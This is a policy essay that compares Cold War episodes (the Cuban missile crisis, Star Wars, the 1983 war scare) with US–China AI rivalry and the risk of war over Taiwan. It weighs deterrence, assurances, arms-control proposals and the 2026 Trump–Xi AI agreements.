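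But Khrushchev had just backed down, and his main public gain was an American promise not to invade Cuba, so he had good reason to say that this was what he had wanted all along. The balance of power evidently mattered to him as well, because in the same conversation he boasted that the missiles had made the Americans understand, "perhaps for the first time", that Soviet weapons were at least as strong as theirs.

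Berlin may also have been a motive. Khrushchev had repeatedly failed to get his way there and blamed American military superiority. Missiles in Cuba might have let him try again from a stronger position, which worried Kennedy. But Khrushchev told the Czechoslovaks that he had talked about Berlin that autumn to distract the Americans from Cuba. If that is true, Berlin is a less likely motive.

The dates don't settle how Gilpatric's speech affected Khrushchev. Khrushchev dropped his deadline for an agreement on Berlin four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech can't have caused that retreat. Khrushchev's memoir traces the idea of sending missiles to Cuba to a visit to Bulgaria in May 1962, seven months after the speech. But Garthoff, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, warns that Khrushchev produced the memoir from memory, without official records, and told the story as he wanted people to remember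 it.

All three motives probably played a part, and the speech itself probably played a fairly small one. Khrushchev would have worried about the American lead even if Gilpatric had said nothing, although he might have bluffed for longer. According to Kahan and Long, the Kennedy administration also saw a danger in silence, fearing that Khrushchev would bring the world close to war if he thought Americans still believed in the missile gap.

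Khrushchev was willing to gamble over the balance of power, but not to start a war. He said after the crisis that the United States and the Soviet Union had been "truly on the verge of war". During it, Fidel Castro had urged him to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded Cuba. Khrushchev was appalled, and told the Czechoslovaks that a first strike could not knock out an opponent with missiles underground and on submarines, and that millions of Soviet citizens would die.

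### Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan to develop defences that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars because some of the proposed weapons were lasers in space.

Writers on SDI long relied almost entirely on American sources, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet side from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee who worked on the defence industry.

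Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. They had a point, because a shield that would fail against a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. But they did little in response at first. The commission in charge of the military industry met about 20 times in the third quarter of 1983, and none of those meetings dealt with SDI.

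Another commission, under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, studied whether the technology would work. Soviet engineers had spent years trying to build lasers that could shoot down warheads and had given up in 1978, so they knew how hard it was. Velikhov's commission concluded that even prototypes of such weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

The Soviet defence industry wanted to match SDI anyway. In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based defences and one on weapons in space. They were supposed to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed it. Many of the projects dated from the 1970s, and their designers were using SDI as a new argument for funding them.

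One of these was Skif, a laser weapon for attacking satellites. Engineers rushed to launch a mock-up, but by the time it was ready in May 1987, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to negotiate limits on weapons in space. Officials cancelled most of the mock-up's experiments, and a software error then kept it from reaching orbit.

By then Soviet officials were working on a cheaper answer. In October 1986, two days after a summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American missile shield, and in July 1987 the Soviet Defense Council received a detailed plan. Missiles could burn their fuel faster to give lasers less time to hit them, spin so that a beam could not heat one spot, or release decoys. Engineers also studied a heavy missile with eight second stages instead of one, so that the shield would face many more targets early in the flight. Other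 weapons would attack the American satellites.

Most of the Soviet plan required no technical breakthrough. None of the changes to the missiles went into service, because they were a precaution in case arms talks failed or the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences. But Podvig thinks the plan gave Soviet leaders the confidence to accept arms reductions without first getting limits on SDI.

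Reagan's admirers argue that SDI helped end the Cold War by showing Soviet leaders they could not keep up. Podvig disagrees, noting that the Soviet response put little extra strain on the economy because the most expensive projects already existed. At Reykjavik, Soviet negotiators offered large cuts in nuclear weapons and then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Podvig concludes that SDI mostly emboldened Soviet hardliners, as the spiral model would predict. Kataev's papers come from one part of the government, though, and are probably a better guide to the industry's plans than to Gorbachev's fears.

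The Soviet programme to match SDI came more than two years after Reagan's speech, and the plan to defeat it came more than four years after. Soviet officials could move much faster when they had American hardware to respond to. In November 1984 they approved an aircraft-launched anti-satellite weapon two weeks after the second American test of a similar one. The sixteen months since the AI Action Plan may therefore be too short to show how Beijing will respond.

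### The war scare of 1983

SDI was only one of Soviet leaders' worries in 1983. That November, the United States was due to start putting missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet territory very quickly. Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the Soviet Union and its allies feared that accurate American missiles would destroy most of the Soviet arsenal and SDI would stop the rest.

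The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was already developing a system to detect preparations for a surprise attack. It called the project RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. The proposed warning signs included unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

From 7 to 11 November NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which commanders rehearsed moving from conventional to nuclear war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. Many historians have described the episode as one of the times the world came closest to nuclear war.

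The National Security Archive (2025), a private research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected evidence that the danger was real. American intelligence detected an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, then a senior intelligence officer with the American air force in Europe, advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the board found Perroots had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

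Miles used archives from across the former Soviet bloc and reached a much less alarming conclusion. RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said the fundamental decisions about the project had yet to be made. East German and Czechoslovak officers knew what NATO was rehearsing, and a spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo discussed domestic matters at its next meeting. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise began rehearsing the use of nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders should have been most alert.

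Miles makes a strong case that the Politburo did not expect an attack. Fear among the forces in the field is harder to rule out. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and much of the calmer testimony comes from former officials who might not want to admit to a panic. The National Security Archive cites a complaint in a Soviet military journal from February 1984 that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from preparations for an attack. If Perroots had given different advice, the two sides' air forces could have alarmed each other even if the Politburo was calm.

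Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union during the exercise, had described another fear in July 1981, when he still ran the KGB. He thought the Americans did not want to start a war, but he expected them to seek military superiority so that they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". A Chinese leader might have a similar fear about an American lead in AGI. As leader, Andropov called for better relations with the United States and told his allies they should try to steer it away from extreme measures.

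Reagan seems to have been surprised that anyone in Moscow was afraid. In his diary that November, he wrote that the Soviets were paranoid about being attacked and that someone ought to tell them Americans had no such intention. Like Acheson in Jervis's account, he had wrongly assumed that a rival could see America's peaceful intentions.

### How well the cases fit AI and Taiwan

After each American display of superiority, Soviet leaders put more effort into weapons at home, although they soon cut back their attempt to copy SDI. They took a very dangerous step abroad that was clearly linked to the American lead only in Cuba, and they never went to war over that lead. China's launch of an AI science system and its spending on chips look more like the Soviet weapons effort at home than the step in Cuba.

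Cuba is still a worrying precedent, because Khrushchev was looking for a shortcut. He could not afford to match the American missile force quickly, and putting missiles on an island close to the United States was a cheaper way to narrow the gap. Taiwan might look like a similar shortcut to Chinese leaders if they decided that they could not catch up in AI. But Khrushchev was sending weapons to an ally that had agreed to take them, and he hoped to finish in secret. China could not blockade or invade Taiwan in secret, and either move could start a war at once. Covert sabotage of American data centres would be closer to what Khrushchev tried in Cuba.

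Soviet leaders also never had a target like TSMC. Most of the uranium for the first American bombs came from the Belgian Congo, which was out of Stalin's reach. West Berlin was within his reach but made nothing the American arsenal needed. The Soviet cases therefore can't show what a worried leader does when a disputed territory just off the coast makes the rival's most important component.

China's nuclear weapons are a reason for more optimism. Stalin had none when the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, and he still chose to catch up rather than fight. China has hundreds, so an American lead in AI should leave it less exposed than the Soviet Union was in 1945, unless AGI enabled the United States to find and destroy those weapons.

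AI progress is harder to check than Cold War technologies were. By 1961 American satellites could photograph missile sites, and Khrushchev could compare Gilpatric's claims with his own records. Velikhov's commission could judge SDI from laser physics and what Soviet engineers had already tried. Chinese researchers can test the AI models American companies release, and Li Yan's sceptical article about the Genesis Mission is a small public counterpart to Velikhov's report. But they can't easily measure models that companies keep to themselves, or calculate how quickly AI might improve AI.

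Soviet leaders became less worried about SDI once experts had told them roughly when it might work and how to defeat it cheaply. A Chinese commission on AGI would struggle to estimate when it might arrive and might not find a cheap countermeasure. The decoys and hidden submarines that Fearon discusses could protect China's nuclear weapons, but not its economy or its plans to take Taiwan.

The American government also had much more control over what it announced than it has over forecasts about AI. Kennedy read Gilpatric's speech in advance, his national security adviser wrote parts of it, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk made changes. Kennedy could have toned it down if he had wanted to calm Moscow. An AI executive doesn't need official approval to forecast that AGI is two years away, and a president who disagrees can't stop Chinese officials from reading the forecast.

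People who wanted money for weapons influenced the Cold War too. Gilpatric recalled that the US Air Force first asked for several thousand Minuteman missiles and lobbied hard against the administration's decision to buy 1,000. Soviet weapons designers used SDI to win money for projects they already wanted. China's AI companies and armed forces could use American boasts about AGI in the same way, and some of the alarm that reached Xi would then come from people who hoped to benefit from it.

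### Why three peaceful endings do not give a probability

These three cases are far too few to show that announcing superiority is safe. Even if each episode had a 30 per cent chance of ending in war, all three would still end peacefully about 34 per cent of the time.

With so few cases, a statistical estimate of the chance of war depends mostly on what the statistician assumes beforehand. One old rule adds an imaginary war and an imaginary peaceful ending, which gives a 20 per cent chance of war next time. Another standard method adds half of each and gives 12.5 per cent. Both also treat the episodes as separate trials of the same thing, but the same two countries were involved each time, and their leaders learned from one crisis how to behave in the next.

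New documents can also change what counts as a near miss. Miles points out that so few such cases exist that reinterpreting one changes how we understand them all. There were two close calls, in 1962 and 1983, if Gordievsky is right, but only the first if Miles is.

The choice of cases matters even more, because all three come from the Cold War, which did not end in a war between the superpowers. An earlier American buildup was followed by war. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 per cent, and Japanese planners could see that their own fleet would soon fall far behind. A year later the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and went on to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The parallel with China is imperfect, because neither country had nuclear weapons then and Japan wanted the oil for itself, whereas China might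 attack Taiwan just to keep chips from the Americans. But Japan faced an embargo and a rival's public plan to pull ahead, with a vital resource within reach, and in those respects its position resembles China's today more than any of the Soviet cases does.

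## Can the same signals deter a war over Taiwan?

Most of the big warships that Congress ordered in July 1940 weren't ready until 1943 or later, so the order alarmed Japan's leaders without making an attack in 1941 any harder. If the ships had already been at sea, Japan might have held back. Similarly, some American AI could help defend Taiwan today, but much of the talk is about a future lead, which might alarm Beijing without deterring it.

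### The case for deterrence

China's leaders are unlikely to attack Taiwan if they expect to lose, and an obvious American lead in AI would give them reasons to expect that. They would be sending an inexperienced army across about a hundred miles of sea. American software might find their ships faster, break into their networks and direct large numbers of drones, and China's leaders couldn't know in advance how well any of it worked. American intelligence agencies say Chinese officials already think an amphibious invasion would carry a high risk of failure, so a little more doubt might be enough to stop them.

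Kathleen Hicks, the Pentagon's second-ranking official under Biden, said in September 2023 that she wanted China's leaders to consider the risks of aggression every day and conclude that "today is not the day". The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* quotes the remark.

Talk of AI dominance could also make the American commitment to Taiwan more believable, even when the speakers don't mention Taiwan. Chinese planners have to guess whether Americans would risk war with a nuclear power over an island on the other side of the Pacific. If American leaders say that winning the AI race is vital, and the chips they need come from Taiwan, they have a strong reason to defend the island. That effect will weaken as TSMC's Arizona plants make more of those chips.

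American allies hear these signals too. Japan hosts the main American bases near Taiwan, and its government would have to decide quickly in a war whether to let American forces fight from them. It might find that decision easier if it expected the United States to stay ahead of China for decades. Gilpatric had allied governments in mind as well as Moscow when he advertised American missiles in 1961.

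Leopold Aschenbrenner hopes that a large enough American lead would result in a settlement with China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that a close race would be the most dangerous kind. He wants the United States to offer China a deal once America is clearly going to win. China would accept limits on dangerous AI, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. He intends the offer partly to prevent a last-ditch Chinese attack on Western AI projects.

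Anthropic also expected a large American lead in AI to help safety talks. China appears to have responded to the Golden Dome missile-defence project with an interest in arms control in space, which lends some support to that expectation.

Deterrence is hard to test, because peace looks the same whether deterrence prevented a war or nobody wanted one. The fall in Chinese flights near Taiwan in 2026 fits the other explanations as well as it fits deterrence.

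### AI that could help defend Taiwan now

Hicks was talking about weapons. She had just launched the Replicator Initiative to give American forces thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous drones, boats and other systems. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the United States can lose dozens of ships and run out of long-range munitions within a week in war games about Taiwan. The center says small unmanned systems might help because they cost less, need fewer people and can operate closer to the Chinese coast. They would also force China to spread its defences over many more targets.

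The Belfer Center's report, which covers Replicator up to December 2024, was much less optimistic about how soon the best of these weapons would arrive. It estimated that fully autonomous systems, which could finish a mission after jamming cut them off from their operators, were at least five years from being ready to defend Taiwan. Drones in Ukraine had already become less effective as both armies learned to jam them.

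The report also considered a blockade China's most likely strategy, and doubted that American leaders would risk escalation by using fully autonomous weapons against one. They would probably use autonomous systems only to gather intelligence or deploy smart mines. A blockade would also be enough to keep Taiwan's chips from reaching America. So if fear of American AI led Beijing to attack, it would most likely choose a blockade, against which these weapons may be least useful.

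The Belfer Center expected Replicator to worsen the security dilemma as well. China might respond by building more autonomous weapons and more defences against them, and it could win that contest because it can make drones more cheaply. But a drone that can sink a landing ship in the Taiwan Strait makes an invasion harder without threatening the Communist Party's survival or giving Beijing much reason to think that waiting will end in subjugation.

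By contrast, the promise of a future lead in AGI can't help stop an invasion this year, but it gives Chinese leaders who believe it an immediate reason to worry about their long-term position. The commercial models on the Pentagon's classified networks fall somewhere in between. They may already help with planning, but outsiders can't tell how much.

Secrecy weakens the deterrent. The Pentagon kept quiet about many of the systems it had chosen for Replicator and how it would use them. The Belfer Center thought this protected the technology, but a weapon can deter China only if China knows about it. American officials have said much less about the AI most likely to stop an invasion than about the AI most likely to frighten a rival.

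### Why a threat needs an assurance

Deterrence works only if the other side would be better off holding back, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A gunman who says "one more step and I shoot" is also promising not to shoot if the other person stops. Someone who expects to be shot either way may as well attack.

Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen applied this to Taiwan in Foreign Affairs in 2023. They supported stronger defences for the island, but warned that threats alone would not deter Beijing if it thought that holding back would mean losing any chance of unification. They wanted Washington to make clear that it did not support Taiwan's independence and did not rule out a peaceful settlement.

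AI makes an assurance harder to give. An American president can promise not to change Taiwan's status if China holds back. But if Chinese leaders believe that the United States will soon have a decisive advantage whatever China does, holding back doesn't protect them. A claim that America will dominate China permanently is not conditional on anything China does, so leaders who believed it would have little to gain by waiting.

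Aschenbrenner's deal is meant to reassure China, but it comes late. He would offer it once America's victory was clear, when Chinese leaders would be most tempted to attack and have least reason to trust the promise. A later American government with a decisive advantage could change the terms, and China could do nothing about it. An assurance would be more believable if it came earlier, while China could still punish the United States for breaking it.

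Others see Beijing as opportunistic. They think Chinese leaders want Taiwan whatever happens in AI and are waiting for good odds. If the United States slowed its AI work or sold China more chips, they expect Beijing would take the concession and keep preparing. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* gives this view some support. It judged in May 2026 that Xi's talk of "strategic stability" seemed meant to buy time, and that Beijing also wanted to forestall new tariffs and export controls and have Washington restrain Taiwan.

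Governments usually try to delay a confrontation when they expect their position to improve. If CSIS is right, Xi is not behaving like a leader who sees a closing window, although China could use the extra years to prepare a stronger attack. The fear that Beijing would seize an opportunity to attack is a good reason not to weaken Taiwan's defences or give away valuable technology. It is a much weaker reason to keep talking about dominating China, because toning down the speeches would not reduce Taiwan's supply of weapons.

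### Which effect is larger?

The earlier example with invented numbers can represent both arguments. In it, q is the probability Chinese leaders assign to permanent defeat in AI if they don't fight, and fighting is the better choice when 50q is larger than the net loss from war. If that loss is 10, fighting is the better choice when q is above 0.2.

Suppose an American announcement raises q from 0.1 to 0.3. If it comes with weapons that raise the net losses in a war from 10 to 20, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Chinese leaders are much more worried about American AI, but they hold back because q is still below the threshold. If the same announcement comes without the weapons, the threshold stays at 0.2 and q is above it, so the announcement provokes a war.

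| Situation | q | Saving from war | Net cost of war | War compared with peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | Worse by 5 |
| Announcement with weapons | 0.3 | 15 | 20 | Worse by 5 |
| Announcement alone | 0.3 | 15 | 10 | Better by 5 |
| Announcement with an assurance | 0.3 | 9 | 10 | Worse by 1 |

The weapons achieve less than the higher threshold suggests. War would leave Beijing 5 points worse off than peace both before and after the announcement, so the extra cost has only cancelled out the extra fear. In this example, the cost of war has to rise by half a point for each percentage point that a signal adds to q, just to keep war as unattractive as before.

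Timing matters as much as size. A speech can raise q within a day, while weapons take years to build. If q rises to 0.3 now and the weapons arrive in five years, Beijing would gain from going to war during those five years but not afterward, so the speech would have created a closing window. Washington could avoid this by fielding the weapons first and talking about dominance later, or not at all.

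An assurance reduces the loss that Beijing expects from coming second. In the last row of the table, Chinese leaders trust an American promise enough to expect a loss of 60 instead of 100. War halves the chance of that loss, so it reduces their expected loss by only 30q, or 9. That is slightly less than what they would lose by fighting, even without new weapons.

No assurance about AI would help if the net cost of war were zero or less. Beijing would then want Taiwan so badly, or expect such an easy victory, that it would gain from a war even if it had no fear of American AI. Only a higher cost could stop it. People who fear an opportunistic Beijing have this situation in mind.

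### Would a faster, more open race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of a volume written with colleagues, sees more danger in a long period of uncertainty than in AGI itself. Her example is the early Cold War, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would shorten the period of uncertainty by moving quickly and openly. Labs could keep their code and data secret, but outsiders would need to see test results and the scale of training so that they could adjust their expectations gradually.

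Kreps also expects AGI itself to make crises safer. It could predict what a blockade would do to an economy, or how an adversary would interpret a military move. If both governments tested their systems in similar ways, they might at least agree on the likely consequences. A forecast that a blockade of Taiwan would ruin China's economy could make Beijing more careful, though a forecast that the blockade would succeed could make it less careful.

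She accepts that the first country to disclose its progress risks falling behind one that keeps its progress secret. She thinks China might decide that secrecy gives it an edge.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objects in the same volume that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. AI companies had sometimes held back a new model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test one. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

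Brundage also fears that governments would have too little time to think. The Cold War rivals took years to learn to deter each other and set up crisis communication channels, but the balance in AI could change within weeks. A government that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even with poor information. He describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can step in, much as trading programs did in the stock-market crash of May 2010.

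Brundage's objection seems stronger, partly because AI has advanced so quickly. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so racing might have spared the world decades of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people, and progress in 2026 has looked much closer to his forecast. If the uncertain period is already short, racing shortens it only a little and leaves Beijing less time to adjust to a steeper shift in power. Labs could still adopt the other half of Kreps's proposal, which is to disclose more, without speeding up.

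### Combining strength with assurance

In his chapter in the volume, Karl Mueller describes how governments could use denial, punishment and reassurance to discourage attacks on their AI programmes. Most of his advice applies to Taiwan too.

Denial means making an attack unlikely to achieve its purpose. A country can shoot down missiles, hide or harden its facilities, and spread them out so that no single loss would cripple it. TSMC's plants in Taiwan are an obvious weak point. If American companies held large stocks of chips, a blockade would do them less harm. Beijing would then have to be more certain of losing the AI race before war seemed worthwhile, and the United States would not have to threaten China. But the United States has to pay for these measures in advance, and an attacker can still choose whichever weak points remain.

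Punishment means threatening to retaliate. It looks cheaper because the United States already has the forces, but Beijing has to believe the threat. Beijing would probably believe that the United States would retaliate for a missile strike on American data centres, but it would be much less likely to believe this about a cyberattack that nobody could trace. Threatening to retaliate only against Chinese AI might not be enough, since Mueller notes that a country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI to destroy its opponent's more valuable AI.

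Reassurance means making peace look better than attacking. Mueller expects this to be difficult between the United States and China, because reputations change slowly and foreign audiences notice whatever fits their suspicions. When a government's words and actions conflict, he expects the actions to count for more. His options include joint AI projects between American and Chinese companies and greater openness about American plans. A more extreme option, which he connects with the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction, is to deliberately leave American AI facilities exposed to attack.

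Some of these measures conflict. The United States can't both fully protect its data centres and leave them exposed to reassure China. Sharing technology might reduce Chinese suspicion, but it would also make China stronger. Mueller most favours steps that help one strategy without undermining another, such as making the AI industry more resilient and getting better at tracing attacks.

In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed a strategy based on resilience, called AGI Rideout. The United States would concentrate on avoiding disaster, without trying to win the race or slow it. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt, develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, and keep its long-term options open. They drew on developments that made the Cold War nuclear balance more stable. Missile submarines had that effect because a government whose weapons could survive a surprise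 attack had less reason to strike first. A president who adopted Rideout would have little need to give speeches about dominance, since the strategy doesn't depend on who is ahead.

Mazarr proposes combining resilience with promises. The United States and China would each formally commit not to attack the other's AI programme, and the United States would use its new AI capabilities with enough restraint not to seem bent on subjugating others. The pledge would address the reasonable Chinese worry that the United States might use force to keep a monopoly on AGI. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but he sees them as a base for further steps. He says most reports suggest that Chinese experts don't yet see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching, so Washington may still have time to offer assurances before anyone in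 Beijing feels desperate.

AI companies have proposed limits of their own. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

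If American labs kept to such a limit, a sudden American breakthrough would be less likely, and China would have less reason for a preventive attack. But Beijing would want to verify that the labs were complying, which would be hard with a measure that companies can game. Chinese commentators have taken earlier calls for a slowdown as attempts to hold China back. They might be less suspicious of a limit that Chinese researchers had helped design.

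### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and each meeting produced some kind of understanding about AI. In Beijing in May, they agreed to build what the White House fact sheet calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compared the American and Chinese accounts and found that the two governments meant different things by the phrase. Fox News noted that the American summary of the talks left out Taiwan, which was central to the Chinese one.

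After the May meeting, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Neither government wants terrorists to have such models, so the protocol would require little trust, but it would also do little to reduce either country's fear of the other.

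The two governments planned to hold their first AI talks under Trump in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Supporters of the deterrence case could argue that the American lead brought China to the talks. But Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. If Chinese officials believe this, they are unlikely to offer the concessions that Aschenbrenner expects from a country that knows it has lost.

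When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel to handle serious AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

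CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications. Those communications could be more useful around Taiwan than the AI channel, since the two countries' forces operate close to each other there. Brundage had observed that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel before anything so frightening had happened. But he also warned that hotlines might be too slow to stop a flash war.

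Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports what Bessent told CNBC the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. This promise is broader than the one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

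But the leaders don't seem to have put the promise in writing. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the military agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is unclear whether a blockade would count as a major operation, or whether a commander who took only a few seconds to approve a machine's list of targets would count as involved.

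Xinhua also reports that Trump said the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". That is one of the assurances Glaser, Weiss and Christensen had recommended, and it may have done more to reduce the risk of war than anything the leaders said about AI.

Bessent's interview mixed assurance with talk of supremacy. He said competition in AI would not affect the military agreement. He also said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that China was probably many years behind in chips. A nervous Chinese official could reasonably pay more attention to the talk of supremacy.

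The reported agreements don't limit how fast either country develops AI or specify what the United States would do with a large lead. Those subjects matter most to a leader who fears a closing window. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

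### Would Beijing keep its side of a bargain?

Many American sceptics expect that China would cheat on any agreement limiting AI. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not hack American companies to steal commercial secrets. The hacking seemed to fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise. The Belfer Center describes Beijing's "consistent disregard for international law" as one of its advantages in an arms race over autonomous weapons.

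Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Any government could easily hide military systems among civilian ones, and inspectors with enough access to catch it would also learn its industrial secrets and military weaknesses. China therefore has as much reason to worry about American cheating as the United States has to worry about Chinese cheating.

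They suggest an "AI cartel" of leading governments and companies instead. Members would give military AI its own hardware, digital watermarks or safety procedures, so that others could tell it apart from civilian AI. Companies might join to win government business or avoid losing access to valuable markets. If this worked, a rival would have less reason to suspect that a new data centre was for military use, which, in Jervis's view, makes the security dilemma milder. But governments would be tempted to leave the markings off their most secret systems, which would worry a rival most.

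Brundage is more hopeful about inspections. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore start by locating the chips. They would also have to learn who was using them and for what, which is harder when companies rent computing power abroad. Better algorithms would let a cheat do more with fewer chips.

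The danger from cheating depends on what the agreement covers. If China secretly ignored a limit on AI development, it could overtake American labs that were keeping to it. If it secretly let machines make military decisions, it might gain some speed in battle, but it would also be more likely to end up in a war it didn't want. An incident channel does little harm even if the other side never answers. Trump and Xi have so far chosen agreements that require little trust. A mutual limit on the pace of AI development would do more to calm fears of a closing window, but the two governments would have to trust each other much more.
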